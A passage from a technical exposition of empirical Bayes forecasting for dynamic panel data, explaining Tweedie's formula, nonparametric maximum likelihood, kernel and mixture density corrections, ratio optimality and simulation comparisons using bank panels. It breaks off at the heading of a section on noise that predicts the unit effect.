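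The forecaster has to choose K. EM may stop at a local peak of the likelihood, so it is sensible to run it from several starting guesses. An unrestricted fit can also produce components that are too narrow. Every λ̂_i contains noise of variance s², so no genuine component can have a variance below s². Suppose EM fits a component of variance 0.15 to a few banks that happen to lie close together. The correction for a bank near that component is then −1.67 times its distance from the component's mean, which moves the bank's estimate past the mean.

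### Nonparametric maximum likelihood

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1956 how to estimate the distribution of unit effects by maximum likelihood without giving it a shape. Their estimate restricts p to the densities that the model allows, which are those that result from adding normal noise of variance s² to some prior. The forecaster lays down a grid of possible effects t_1, …, t_m, writes

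p(x) = Σ_k g_k (1/s) φ((x − t_k)/s),

and chooses weights g_k, which are nonnegative and add up to one, to make the observed estimates as probable as possible. This looks like a mixture, but the means and variances are fixed and only the weights are unknown. As a result the problem is convex, so any local solution is also the global one.

For decades the method was slow because statisticians computed it with the EM algorithm. Koenker and Gu compute it quickly on a fine grid using convex optimisation. Liu and colleagues use Koenker and Gu's software with 300 grid points.

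There is no bandwidth or K to choose. The solution puts positive weight on only a few grid points, and when the prior has thin tails their number grows roughly with ln N. Koenker and Gu illustrate this with 1,000 observations whose true effects follow a lognormal distribution shifted by 3, with noise variance 1. Only 13 grid points receive a weight above 0.001. They call the result "quite terrible" as an estimate of the smooth lognormal density, but its posterior means are very close to the correct ones except in the far right tail. The earlier discussion of deconvolution explains why.

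The method estimates a prior, which Efron calls "g-modeling", as opposed to "f-modeling", which fits the density of the estimates directly. A practical advantage is that its posterior means never fall as the estimate rises, because they come from an actual prior, whereas those based on a kernel density estimate can. Koenker and Gu describe this monotonicity as awkward to impose on standard density estimators, although Koenker and Mizera developed a density estimator in 2014 that satisfies it.

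The estimate is hard to compute when the units differ in more than two respects, because each added dimension multiplies the number of grid points. Liu and colleagues used it only in the simulation where the unit effects were unrelated to the starting values, since the software did not cover the other case. Because the estimate has only a few mass points, the posterior mean also oscillates around the correct curve where data are sparse. Efron instead uses a prior whose log density is a smooth spline, which removes the mass points but requires the analyst to choose the spline's form and a penalty.

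### Winners and losers

All four methods are least reliable for the banks with the highest and lowest estimates, which also need the largest corrections. The slope of the log density is p′/p, and both p′ and p are close to zero in the tails. The next table shows the size of the problem for 1,000 banks with normal effects and V = 1, a kernel bandwidth of 0.3, and known ρ and σ².

| Unit estimate | Banks above it | Right correction | Average kernel correction | Standard error, kernel | Standard error, normal fit |
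|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 186 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 37 | −0.40 | −0.51 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.60 | −0.76 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The normal fit does so well here because the population is normal. It uses the banks in the middle to extrapolate into the tail, and that extrapolation would be wrong if the population were skewed.

The kernel can fail badly for an isolated bank. Suppose that the highest estimate in a skewed population is 6.5 and the next is 5.5, which is an ordinary gap so far out in the tail. With B = 0.3, almost all the weight falls on the nearest neighbour, so m_i is close to 5.5 and the correction is about 3.8 × (5.5 − 6.5) = −3.8, when the right correction is about −0.3. The forecaster would give the bank with the best record an intercept of 2.7. If the kernel included the bank itself, m_i would be almost 6.5 and the correction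 almost zero. Neither correction reflects how fast the density is falling.

Liu and colleagues cap the absolute size of the posterior mean at a level that rises slowly with N. This rules out absurdly large values but would still allow 2.7. Limiting the correction itself, as in the limited-translation rule that Efron and Morris applied to baseball players, would work better here. A limit of one standard deviation of the noise would hold the correction to −0.5.

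Simulations by Liu and colleagues show the same pattern. They plotted the estimated corrections from 1,000 simulated panels with skewed effects and V = 1. All the methods came fairly close to the correct curve for estimates below 5, but above 5 the kernel corrections varied widely from panel to panel. When all the units were identical, every method was accurate between −1 and 1, two standard deviations of the noise on either side, and less accurate beyond that range. They conclude that forecasting winners and losers "remains difficult". These errors have little effect on the average over all the banks because few banks are affected, but they would matter to a supervisor interested in the top of the list.

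### Conditioning on more variables

Each additional variable in the density leaves a bank with fewer close neighbours. With independent normal variables and a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations, a bank at the average of every variable has about 236 of 1,000 banks within one bandwidth of it in one dimension, 56 in two, 13 in three, 3 in four and fewer than one in five. A kernel estimate of the five-dimensional density in the bank model with macroeconomic responses would therefore depend almost entirely on the bandwidth.

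In their 2017 draft, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing a long list of conditioning variables with a summary, such as each variable's average over time. This assumes that the unit effects depend on the history only through that average. Parametric densities work better in many dimensions. A normal density in five dimensions has 20 parameters and a mixture of three normals has 62. Both are feasible to fit with 1,000 banks, but the mixture would be hard to fit with 50.

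### Tuning on the last observed period

The bandwidth b and the number of mixture components K should be chosen for forecast accuracy, which can be measured within the panel. Liu and colleagues set aside the last observed period, re-estimate ρ and σ² from the remaining data, forecast Y_iT for all units with each candidate value of b or K, and keep the value with the smallest average squared error. They then use the full sample to forecast Y_i,T+1. In their simulations, the kernel estimator with b chosen this way did nearly as well as with the best fixed b. The procedure selected many mixture components when the density had a long right tail and few when it was close to normal.

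The same period-T shocks enter every candidate's forecast errors, so the difference between two candidates' average squared errors is estimated more precisely than either average. With 1,000 units and σ² = 1, if the two candidates' forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of the difference in average squared error is about 0.007.

The test uses one period fewer than the real task. With four quarters, the noise variance in the trial is therefore 0.33 instead of 0.25 and the density is smoother, which may favour a slightly different bandwidth. The test also gives most weight to the middle of the distribution, as usual. For the 5 per cent of units with the highest latest outcomes, a wider kernel than b = 1.5 worked better in the skewed simulation because it smoothed the thin right tail. Someone who cares mainly about those units could choose b using only the errors for those units.

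### Modelling the slope directly

Every method so far estimates a density and then differentiates its log. Sugasawa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Tweedie's Formula*, skip the density and model the slope itself, which statisticians call the score. Write h(x) for the right slope and ĥ(x) for an estimate of it. The two posterior means differ by s²(ĥ − h), and the squared distance from the oracle's posterior mean adds directly to the risk. The excess risk per unit is therefore

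s⁴ E[(ĥ(λ̂_i) − h(λ̂_i))²].

The expectation is the Fisher divergence between the estimated and true densities. With ĥ = 0, the formula gives the plug-in predictor's excess risk, as before.

The forecaster can't compute this quantity because h is unknown, but integration by parts removes the difficulty. The cross term is E[ĥh] = ∫ ĥ(x) p′(x) dx = −∫ ĥ′(x) p(x) dx = −E[ĥ′], so

E[(ĥ − h)²] = E[ĥ²] + 2E[ĥ′] + a constant that does not depend on ĥ.

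The sample average of ĥ² + 2ĥ′ estimates the part of ĥ's mean squared error that depends on the choice of ĥ. This criterion is the Hyvärinen score, which is equivalent to Stein's unbiased estimate of risk. If ĥ is a weighted sum of known functions of x, the criterion is quadratic in the weights, so a single matrix calculation gives the best weights. With only one function, x itself, the weight is −N/Σ_j λ̂_j², and the resulting correction is the James–Stein rule with N in place of N − 2.

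With more functions, the slope can bend and depend on other variables. Sugasawa and Zhao use powers of the estimate and smooth bumps in the covariates, and add a penalty on large weights. They choose the penalty and the width of the bumps with a leave-one-out criterion, which also has a closed form. Their method does not require the fitted density to integrate to one for each value of the covariates, which is the hard part of estimating a conditional density. They did not study dynamic panels, but a forecaster with a bank panel could estimate ρ and σ² in the usual way and then use the starting value as a covariate.

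The simulations had 300 units, two covariates and noise standard deviations between 1 and 3. Across normal, heavy-tailed and unevenly spread effects, the method had the smallest or nearly the smallest error. Its advantage over linear shrinkage grew as the influence of the covariates became more nonlinear. The method remains weak in the tails. The simulated version modelled the slope of the log density with powers of the estimate up to the square, which implies a cubic log density, and no density over the whole line can have that form. Far enough out on one side, the correction must push estimates away from the centre.

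### Fully Bayesian methods and density forecasts

A stress tester may want the probability that a bank's revenue falls below some level, which requires the whole distribution of Y_i,T+1. Liu (2018), in *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models*, argues that Tweedie's formula does not suit this purpose because it bypasses the distribution of the unit effects. Sugasawa and Zhao show that the slope contains more than the posterior mean. For normal noise,

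E[exp(tλ_i) | λ̂_i] = exp{ λ̂_i t + s²t²/2 + ∫ h(z) dz },

where the integral runs from λ̂_i to λ̂_i + s²t. For a bank with an estimate of 2 in the normal population with V = 1, h(z) = −z/1.25 and the exponent works out to 1.6t + 0.1t². This is the formula for a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, the posterior found earlier. So the slope determines the entire posterior, provided that the forecaster knows it over a range of values and not just at λ̂_i. With an estimated slope the calculation can go wrong, and even the posterior variance may come out negative, in which case Sugasawa and Zhao replace it with a small positive number.

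Koenker and Gu obtain density forecasts more directly, by repeatedly drawing a worker's parameters from the posterior implied by the estimated prior and simulating future earnings from them. Like the other empirical Bayes methods, this treats the estimated prior as if it were exact.

Liu's method accounts for uncertainty about the prior in the forecast. It models the unit effects as a mixture of normals with no fixed number of components and puts a Dirichlet process prior on the mixture. The first component takes a random fraction of the total probability, the second a random fraction of what is left, and so on. A parameter α controls how quickly the remaining probability shrinks. The expected number of components in use among N units is about α ln((α + N)/α), or about seven for α = 1 and N = 1,000. The method also updates α using the data, so the complexity of the mixture depends on the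 data. To let the unit effects depend on the starting values, Liu makes the component means linear in Y_i0 and lets the component weights vary flexibly with it.

The Gibbs sampler, a simulation algorithm, then runs in rounds. Each round draws the component probabilities, the components' means and variances, each unit's component, each unit's λ_i, and finally ρ and the other common parameters, with every draw conditional on the latest values of the rest. The rounds after an initial settling-in period form a sample from the joint posterior. Adding a simulated shock to each draw of λ_i + ρY_iT gives draws from the density forecast, whose mean is the point forecast.

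Moon, Schorfheide and Zhang (2023), in *Bayesian Estimation of Panel Models under Potentially Sparse Heterogeneity*, use a simpler prior for panels in which most units are alike. With probability 1 − q a unit has exactly the common coefficient (the spike), and with probability q it deviates from it by a normal amount with variance v (the slab). The posterior mean of the deviation is the linear shrinkage estimate multiplied by q*, the posterior probability that the unit deviates at all. If the unit's estimated deviation is y and the noise variance is s², then

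q*/(1 − q*) = [q/(1 − q)] × (1 + v/s²)^(−1/2) × exp{ ½ [v/(v + s²)] y²/s² }.

With q = 0.2, v = 1 and s² = 0.25, a bank whose estimate is 0.5 above the common value has a q* of 0.14 and a posterior mean of 0.06. A bank whose estimate is 2 above it has a q* of 0.985 and a posterior mean of 1.58. The linear rule for a population with the same overall variance would give 0.22 and 0.89, leaving too much noise in the first bank's estimate and shrinking the second's too much. Moon and colleagues estimate q and v from the panel, with separate values for each type of coefficient.

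In simulated panels of 500 units and eight periods, a fifth of the units deviated in their intercepts and, independently, a fifth in their persistence. The mean squared error of the estimated intercepts was 0.050 when the model allowed for a spike, 0.070 when it assumed that all units differ, and 0.691 when it assumed that none do. With the true common parameters and the true q and v, it would have been 0.048. When all the units did differ, allowing for a spike raised the error only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.204.

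These methods take much more computing than the corrections above. Moon and colleagues made 5,000 draws for each simulated panel and discarded the first half, and every draw updates the coefficients of every unit. The kernel correction for 1,000 banks needs about a million weights, calculated once, and the conditional-score method solves one small linear system for each tuning value. Liu and colleagues say that the rate at which a fully Bayesian forecast approaches the oracle's is also much harder to establish. Liu proves that the density forecasts converge to the oracle's as N grows, but does not establish the rate.

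For a point forecast the extra computation may not be worthwhile, since most of the uncertainty it adds has no effect on the mean. Even for a density forecast, the uncertainty about the prior is small for most banks in a wide panel. In the running example with V = 1, the variance of next quarter's outcome given the data is 1.2. Sampling error in the kernel correction adds about 0.002 to that variance for a bank with an estimate of 0, and about 0.05, or 4 per cent, for a bank with an estimate of 3.

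## How near the estimated predictor comes to the best possible one

Sampling error in the correction is small for most banks in a wide panel, but the errors add up across a thousand banks. A forecaster can hope at most that the regret becomes unimportant as N grows with T fixed.

### Ratio optimality

Relative regret can be large even when the mean squared error is close to the oracle's. Suppose 1,000 banks have V = 0.001, σ² = 1 and four quarters of data. The oracle's uncertainty about the λ_i adds only 1 to a risk of 1,000. A predictor with a regret of 10 has a mean squared error about 1 per cent above the oracle's, but its squared error in estimating the unit effects is eleven times the oracle's.

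Liu and colleagues use a criterion called ratio optimality, which requires the relative regret to vanish as the panel widens. For every ε₀ > 0,

sup_π [R_N(Ŷ; π) − R_N^opt(π)] / [N × E Var(λ_i | 𝒴_i) + N^ε₀] → 0 as N → ∞.

The first term in the denominator is N times the average posterior variance of the unit effects. The sup_π means the ratio has to vanish even for the least favourable population distribution in some class.

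If the banks' intercepts differ, the denominator grows in proportion to N, so the regret per bank has to go to zero. If all the banks have the same intercept, the oracle uses its exact value, and only N^ε₀ remains in the denominator. With ε₀ = 0.1, this term is about 2 for a thousand banks and about 4 for a million. Because the condition must hold for every positive ε₀, the total regret for identical banks has to grow more slowly than any positive power of N. A power of ln N would be slow enough.

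The plug-in predictor never meets this standard. In the basic model with normal effects, its relative regret is s²/V for any N, and when the banks are identical its regret is Ns². The pooled predictor meets the standard when the banks are identical, because its regret stays bounded, but for any fixed V above zero its regret grows in proportion to N.

### Earlier results for lists of means

The criterion adapts one from Brown and Greenshtein (2009), *Nonparametric empirical Bayes and compound decision approaches to estimation*. They studied n unknown means with one observation of each and normal noise of variance 1, which is a panel with T = 1, ρ = 0 and a known σ². Their oracle can use the whole list of means but has to apply the same function to every observation, so it cannot assign each observation its own true mean.

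Brown and Greenshtein were especially interested in sparse lists, in which nearly all the means are zero. If the share of nonzero means shrinks as n grows, the oracle's average risk goes to zero, and so does the average risk of many mediocre estimators. Proving that the difference between an estimator's average risk and the oracle's vanishes therefore doesn't show that the estimator is good. So they proved that the ratio of the two risks approaches 1 for a posterior mean based on a kernel density estimate.

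Their theorem requires the oracle's total risk to exceed n^ε for some positive ε. This excludes lists of means on which the oracle makes almost no error, such as a list of identical means. The N^ε₀ in the panel criterion replaces this condition, which lets Liu and colleagues include identical units.

The theorem also requires a limit on extreme estimates. One version caps the estimate itself, and another caps the correction at √(3 ln n) standard deviations of the noise. For 1,000 banks with s = 0.5, the second cap is 2.3. Applying it would raise the isolated bank's intercept in the earlier kernel example from 2.7 to 4.2, but the right value is about 6.2, so a cap that is tight enough for the theorem can still allow a bad forecast for one bank.

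Jiang and Zhang (2009), in *General maximum likelihood empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, proved a similar result for nonparametric maximum likelihood under a weaker condition. The oracle's total risk, which is n times its average risk, only has to grow faster than (ln n)⁵, and (ln n)⁵ grows more slowly than any positive power of n. Zhang's earlier estimator, which used Fourier methods, needed the oracle's total risk to be of order √n (ln n)^1.5 or more.

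Jiang and Zhang call this approach "greedy" because it approximates the best of all functions of an observation, while the James–Stein rule approximates only the best linear one. The greedy approach can do worse than the James–Stein rule if estimating the better function adds more error than the function removes.

The gain over linear shrinkage can be very large. In one simulation, 50 of 1,000 means equal 7 and the others are zero. The best linear rule that shrinks towards zero has a total squared error of about 710, and the James–Stein estimator had 716. A threshold method, which sets small estimates to zero, had 57. A forecaster who knew the list of true means, but not which unit had which, could almost always tell which group an observation came from and would have a total of about 4. If the means were normally distributed, the best linear rule would be the best rule of any kind, so a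 more flexible rule could only add estimation error.

### The theorem for panels

In a panel, the forecaster computes the λ̂_i with an estimated ρ, so an error in ρ̂ affects all of them. The unit effects may also depend on the starting values. Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel predictor is still ratio-optimal when it leaves out the bank's own estimate, uses s² + B² in the correction and caps the posterior mean.

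The theorem assumes the basic model, with normal shocks that are independent and have the same variance for every bank. Beyond that, it requires the following:

- The unit effects and starting values must have tails that fall at least exponentially. A few banks may be far from the others, but extreme banks must become rare quickly.
- Among banks with the same λ_i, the starting values must have a bounded, smooth density. This rules out a panel of new firms that all start at zero. A forecaster could drop the starting value from the density in that case, because it would carry no information.
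- The bandwidth must shrink more slowly than any power of N, but fast enough that its product with the cap goes to zero. The cap itself must grow at least as fast as ln N. A data-based choice of the constant b from a fixed range is allowed.
- The errors in ρ̂ and σ̂² must shrink roughly like 1/√N, and very large errors must be rare. The instrumental-variable estimator qualifies once the forecaster limits how far a near-zero denominator can inflate it.

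Another technical condition limits how often the posterior mean can exceed the cap. Liu and colleagues verify that the population conditions hold when (λ_i, Y_i0) is jointly normal or follows a mixture of a limited number of joint normals, with bounded means and variances. The variance of the unit effects may be zero, so these distributions cover banks with identical effects as well as banks with very different ones.

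Because the result is uniform over this class, the same number of banks is enough to reach a given relative regret whichever distribution in the class is the true one. Without uniformity, a thousand banks might be plenty for V = 1 and far too few for V = 0.002, and a forecaster who did not know V could not tell which case applied. The result is uniform only over π, since ρ and σ² stay fixed as N grows. The theorem in the 2017 draft by Liu and colleagues did not take the worst case over π, and it confined the unit effects to an interval that widened slowly with N.

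### Why the total regret grows so slowly

The *Supplement to "Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models"* (Liu, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) proves the theorem by splitting the difference between each forecast and λ_i + ρY_iT into three parts. One part is (ρ̂ − ρ)Y_iT, whose total across units hardly grows with N. The other two come from the kernel estimator, one because it smooths the density and the other because it uses a finite sample.

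Let m be the posterior mean in the true population, and m* the posterior mean in the blurred population that the kernel describes on average, where the noise variance is s² + B². Because m* is the best rule in the blurred population, its risk there is no higher than that of m. As the bandwidth shrinks, the two populations become more alike, and each rule has nearly the same risk in both. So m* is almost as good as m in the true population.

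The adjusted factor s² + B² is essential when the banks are identical, because it leaves m* with no error from smoothing. In the earlier example with B = 0.2, a correction that used s² alone would leave 14 per cent of each bank's luck in its prediction, adding 0.25 × 0.138² = 0.0048 to the squared error per bank, or about 5 for a thousand banks. Because the bandwidth shrinks slowly as N grows, the total would grow almost in proportion to N, which is too fast for ratio optimality.

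The sampling error, by contrast, adds up to about the same total in crowded and sparse stretches of the axis of equal length. Where the density is p, a bank's number of close neighbours is proportional to Np, so the variance of its correction is proportional to 1/(Np). There are also Np banks per unit of length there, so Np cancels when their variances are added.

For a one-dimensional density with s² = 0.25 and B = 0.3, that total is about 0.6 per unit of length, whether the panel has a thousand or ten thousand banks. If most estimates lie between −3 and 3, sampling error adds about 4 to the compound risk. With a thousand banks and V = 1, the oracle's uncertainty about the λ_i contributes 200.

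This cancellation breaks down in the far tails, where a bank may have no neighbours. The proof sets aside banks at points where the density is below N^ε/N, for a small ε. The expected number of such banks in a square with sides of length 2C is at most (2C)²N^ε. The cap limits the harm from each one, and both C and the cap grow more slowly than any power of N. The total harm is therefore smaller than N^ε₀ in the limit if ε is below ε₀.

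### What the theorem leaves open at finite N

The theorem does not give the regret for a panel of a given size. Total regret could grow like (ln N)² or (ln N)³ and still satisfy it, and for 1,000 banks these are 48 and 330. The first is just below the plug-in's regret of 50 in the running example with V = 1, and the second is far above it. Jiang and Zhang's condition has the same limitation, since (ln n)⁵ is larger than n until n reaches about 330,000. The regret in a real panel depends on the constants in front of these terms, and simulations are the practical way to learn about them.

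The proof also covers only the kernel estimator. Jiang and Zhang's theorem applies to maximum likelihood when the noise is known, but not when the forecaster must first estimate ρ. Neither theorem covers a mixture whose number of components the forecaster chooses from the data.

The guarantee is weaker for selected banks. The regret is the sum of the squared distances between the estimated and the oracle forecasts, so the top 5 per cent cannot have a larger regret than the whole panel. But these banks account for about a twentieth of the oracle's uncertainty, so at any given N their relative regret could be about twenty times the panel's, though it must also go to zero as N grows.

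### Simulations with normal unit effects

In the three-period simulation from the 2017 draft, ρ = 0.5 and V = σ² = 1. The noise variance s² is 1/3, so the plug-in's relative regret should be s²/V = 0.333. The simulated value was 0.358, with ρ estimated by the generalised method of moments (GMM).

The posterior-mean predictor with the same ρ̂ and a fitted normal density had a relative regret of 0.030. Most of that seems to come from ρ̂, because the regret fell to 0.005 with quasi-maximum likelihood estimates of the common parameters. Estimating the population mean and variance from a thousand units adds almost no regret if the normal shape is right.

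Raising ρ to 0.95 makes it harder to estimate by GMM, because a highly persistent series gives weaker instruments. The relative regret of the GMM-based posterior mean rose to 0.046. The plug-in's rose only slightly, to 0.380, because the noise in λ̂_i does not depend on the true ρ.

For the 5 per cent of units with the highest latest outcomes, the plug-in's relative regret was 1.42 and its forecasts were too high by a median of 0.56. A hand calculation explains these large errors. With these parameters, the units' estimates average 2.30 above the population mean. The posterior mean moves these estimates a quarter of the way back to that mean, so the plug-in forecast should be too high by 0.57.

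The square of the amount removed averages 0.35 in this group, compared with a posterior variance of 0.25. With the small constant in the denominator, which is 1 in this draft, this gives a relative regret of 1.28. Estimation error in ρ accounts for the rest of the plug-in's relative regret. The same error raised the relative regret of the GMM-based posterior mean to 0.100 in the top group, more than three times its value over all units but still a small fraction of the plug-in's.

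### Simulations with skewed unit effects

The running example uses the sizes from the gamma simulation in the 2018 working paper of Liu and colleagues. That simulation has four populations, ranging from V = 1 to identical units. The table gives the oracle's compound risk for 1,000 units and the relative regrets of the other predictors. "Selected" means that the number of mixture components or the kernel bandwidth was chosen using forecasts of the last observed period.

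| Predictor | V = 1 | V = 0.1 | V = 0.002 | V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (compound risk) | 1177 | 1067 | 1002 | 1000 |
| Plug-in | 0.42 | 2.73 | 61.6 | 123 |
| Pooled | 1.84 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Single normal | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Selected mixture | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Nonparametric maximum likelihood | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Selected kernel | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

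The plug-in's relative regret is very large in the right-hand columns because the oracle has little or no uncertainty about the λ_i there. With four periods and known ρ, the plug-in's compound risk is 1,250 in every column, and its regrets are 73, 183, 248 and 250. The oracle's uncertainty about the λ_i adds 177, 67, 2 and 0 to its risk, and the constant N^0.1 adds about 2 to each denominator. The ratios are therefore 73/179 = 0.41, 183/69 = 2.65, 248/4 = 62 and 250/2 = 125, all within about 3 per cent of the simulated values. Between V = 0.1 and V = 0, the regret less than doubles, but the relative regret rises 45-fold because the denominator falls from about 69 to about 2.

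The same arithmetic explains why the pooled predictor does better than its risk formula implies. With the true ρ, its compound risk is 2,000 when V = 1, which would give a relative regret of 823/179 = 4.6. Liu and colleagues report the same value for a pooled intercept combined with the quasi-maximum-likelihood estimate of ρ. The relative regret falls to 1.84 when the pooled regression uses its own, higher estimate of ρ.

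Mean squared error is easier for a forecaster to interpret than relative regret. Each value below is the relative regret times its denominator, plus the oracle's risk, all divided by 1,000.

| Predictor | V = 1 | V = 0.1 | V = 0.002 | V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.177 | 1.067 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Plug-in | 1.252 | 1.255 | 1.248 | 1.246 |
| Pooled | 1.506 | 1.079 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Selected mixture | 1.184 | 1.070 | 1.003 | 1.001 |

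The selected mixture's mean squared error is lower than the plug-in's by about 5 per cent when V = 1, 15 per cent when V = 0.1 and 20 per cent when the units are nearly or exactly identical. In root mean squared error, the gains are about 3 per cent when V = 1 and 8 per cent when V = 0.1. Compared with the pooled predictor, the gain is 21 per cent when V = 1 and under 1 per cent when V = 0.1.

The pooled predictor has the lower regret in the last two columns, as it should when its assumption is true or almost true, but its advantage over the mixture is less than 1 in a compound risk of about 1,000. If a forecaster who doesn't know V chooses the mixture, the compound risk is less than 0.1 per cent higher than the pooled predictor's if the units turn out to be identical, whereas choosing the pooled predictor gives a mean squared error 27 per cent higher than the mixture's if V turns out to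 be 1.

The methods for estimating the density mostly differ little in mean squared error. When V = 1, the selected kernel, the selected mixture and nonparametric maximum likelihood have errors of 1.185, 1.184 and 1.183, and the single normal has 1.200 because it gets the shape wrong. When all the units are identical, the estimates λ̂_i are normal, so the single normal has the right shape and does best of the four, with a regret of about 0.7. The selected kernel, the only method that the theorem covers, does worst of the three flexible methods in this design. Its regret is about 9, which raises the mean squared error by almost 1 per cent.

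Among the top 5 per cent of units, the plug-in's relative regret was only 0.45 when V = 1, because the gamma distribution has a long right tail and the corrections needed there are small. The selected mixture's was 0.12 and the selected kernel's 0.20. A kernel with the unadjusted rule-of-thumb bandwidth had a relative regret of 1.34 in this group, three times the plug-in's, but 0.09 over all units, so a forecaster who checked only the average would miss this failure.

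When V = 0.1, the top group contains many ordinary units that had good luck. In that group, the plug-in's relative regret was 6.14 and the mixture's was 0.25. The mixture's mean squared error was about half the plug-in's for these highest-ranked units, and 15 per cent lower for the whole panel.

### Unit effects that depend on the starting value

The gamma design favours simple methods in one respect, since the density has only one dimension. In their second simulation, which also has 1,000 units, four periods and ρ = 0.8, Liu and colleagues make λ_i depend on Y_i0 through two branches. Each unit belongs to one of them with probability one half, and its λ_i is normal with variance 0.1 around

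(0.1 + δ) + (0.18 + δ)Y_i0 or (0.1 − δ) + (0.18 − δ)Y_i0.

The branches cross at Y_i0 = −1 and are 2δ(1 + Y_i0) apart at higher starting values. At the average starting value of 5, the distance is 0.6 when δ = 0.05, 1.2 when δ = 0.1 and 3.6 when δ = 0.3. The estimates λ̂_i have a standard deviation of 0.59 within a branch, so the branches blend into one hump at δ = 0.05 and are far apart for most units at δ = 0.3.

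| Predictor | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (compound risk) | 1110 | 1122 | 1093 |
| Plug-in | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Pooled | 0.20 | 0.78 | 4.98 |
| Single normal | 0.15 | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| Selected mixture | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Selected kernel | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The oracle's risk is lowest at δ = 0.3, even though the unit effects differ most there. The branches are so far apart that a unit's own estimate usually identifies its branch, and with the branch known the posterior variance is only 0.1 × 0.25/0.35 = 0.071. If every unit's branch were known, the compound risk would be 1,071.

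A single normal cannot use this, because it fits one line through both branches and treats each branch's distance from the line as ordinary variation in λ_i. At δ = 0.3, the variance around that line is 0.1 + 0.09 × 63.8 = 5.84, where 63.8 is the average of (1 + Y_i0)². The linear rule then moves each estimate only 0.25/(5.84 + 0.25), or 4 per cent, of the way to the line, so it is almost the plug-in predictor. This calculation gives relative regrets of 1.54 at δ = 0.3, 0.52 at δ = 0.1 and 0.15 at δ = 0.05, close to the simulated figures. Estimating the normal's parameters adds very little error, so a larger panel would not help.

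At δ = 0.3, the mean squared error is 1.248 for the plug-in, 1.238 for the single normal and 1.099 for the selected mixture. The mixture's error is 12 per cent lower than the plug-in's, while the normal's is less than 1 per cent lower. For the top 5 per cent of units, the relative regret is 1.91 for the plug-in, 1.64 for the normal and 0.10 for the mixture.

The design suits the mixture unusually well, because the joint density of (λ̂_i, Y_i0) is exactly a mixture of two normals. The number of components still matters. At δ = 0.3, relative regret was 0.40 with the number fixed at three and 0.46 with it fixed at five, compared with 0.06 when it was chosen using the last observed period.

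The kernel had no such advantage, and the second dimension raised its regret more. Its total regret was between 25 and 41, compared with about 7 in the gamma design with V = 1. At δ = 0.3 its mean squared error was still 9 per cent lower than the plug-in's.

In the 2017 draft, Liu and colleagues tested an earlier form of this design with three periods and ρ = 0.5, using a kernel whose bandwidth adapts to the data. When the distribution was almost normal, relative regret was 0.05 for the single normal and 0.18 for the kernel. When the distribution had two clear peaks, relative regret was 1.03 for the single normal, close to the plug-in's 1.07, and 0.30 for the kernel. Simple kernels with fixed bandwidths did worse than the adaptive one in both cases.

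### Smaller and larger panels

All these simulations have 1,000 units, which is close to the size of the bank panels, but they are of little use for judging a panel of 100. The part of the regret that comes from a wrong shape grows in proportion to N, whereas the part that comes from estimating a given number of parameters stays about the same in total.

In the gamma design with V = 1, the plug-in's regret is 0.073 per unit and the shape error of the single normal is 0.023 per unit. With 100 units, the totals would be 7.3 and 2.3. The selected mixture's total regret was about 7 with 1,000 units. If most of that came from estimating its parameters, the total would be similar with 100 units, so the mixture would be no better than the plug-in and the single normal would probably beat both. This extrapolation is rough, since the selection step would probably choose fewer components in a small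 panel, which would reduce the mixture's regret.

In a very large panel, estimation error becomes negligible and only the shape of the density matters. A flexible density could then reduce mean squared error, compared with a single normal, by at most about 2 per cent in the gamma design and 12 per cent in the two-branch design with δ = 0.3.

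## When the noise is uneven, non-normal or shared between units

The basic model assumes that the noise is normal, equally large for every bank and independent between banks, and that each λ_i stays constant. Real bank panels violate these assumptions to some extent.

### Noise variances that differ between units

Suppose bank i has its own noise variance s_i², because its revenue is more volatile than other banks' or its history is shorter. The derivation under normal noise still works among banks that share the same variance, and the formula becomes

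E[λ_i | λ̂_i, s_i²] = λ̂_i + s_i² × (∂/∂λ̂_i) ln p(λ̂_i | s_i²).

The density in Tweedie's correction is now the density of the estimates among banks with the same noise variance. Using each bank's own s_i² with a single density for the whole panel gives the wrong answer.

In an example panel, half the banks have s² = 0.1 and half have s² = 1, and the unit effects in both halves are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A bank from each half has an estimate of 2. Among the precise banks, the estimates have variance 1.1, so the log density has slope −1.82 at 2 and the posterior mean is 1.82. Among the noisy banks, the variance is 2, so the slope is −1 and the posterior mean is 1.00.

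The log density of all the estimates together has a slope of −1.31 at 2. Multiplying this slope by each bank's own variance and adding the result to 2 gives 1.87 for the precise bank, which is nearly right, and 0.69 for the noisy one. The noisy bank gets too large a correction because the precise banks make the common density fall faster than the density of the noisy banks alone. Averaged over all the noisy banks, this raises the squared error in λ_i from 0.50 to 0.54.

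Ignoring the difference in variances is worse. If the linear rule uses the average noise variance of 0.55 for every bank, it gives both banks a posterior mean of 1.29. The average squared error for the precise banks is then 0.17, compared with 0.10 for their raw estimates.

Methods that estimate the prior handle unequal variances easily. Nonparametric maximum likelihood only needs to use s_i instead of s in bank i's likelihood. All banks then help to estimate a single π, and each bank's variance determines how much noise to add to π. Methods that estimate the density directly have more trouble, because few banks share the same variance. Sugasawa and Zhao let the coefficients of their fitted slope vary with the noise variance, and limit the number of parameters by adding the same variance-dependent term to every coefficient. In an application to 1,300 genes, they still split the genes into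 three groups by noise variance and fitted each group separately.

### Noise that predicts the unit effect

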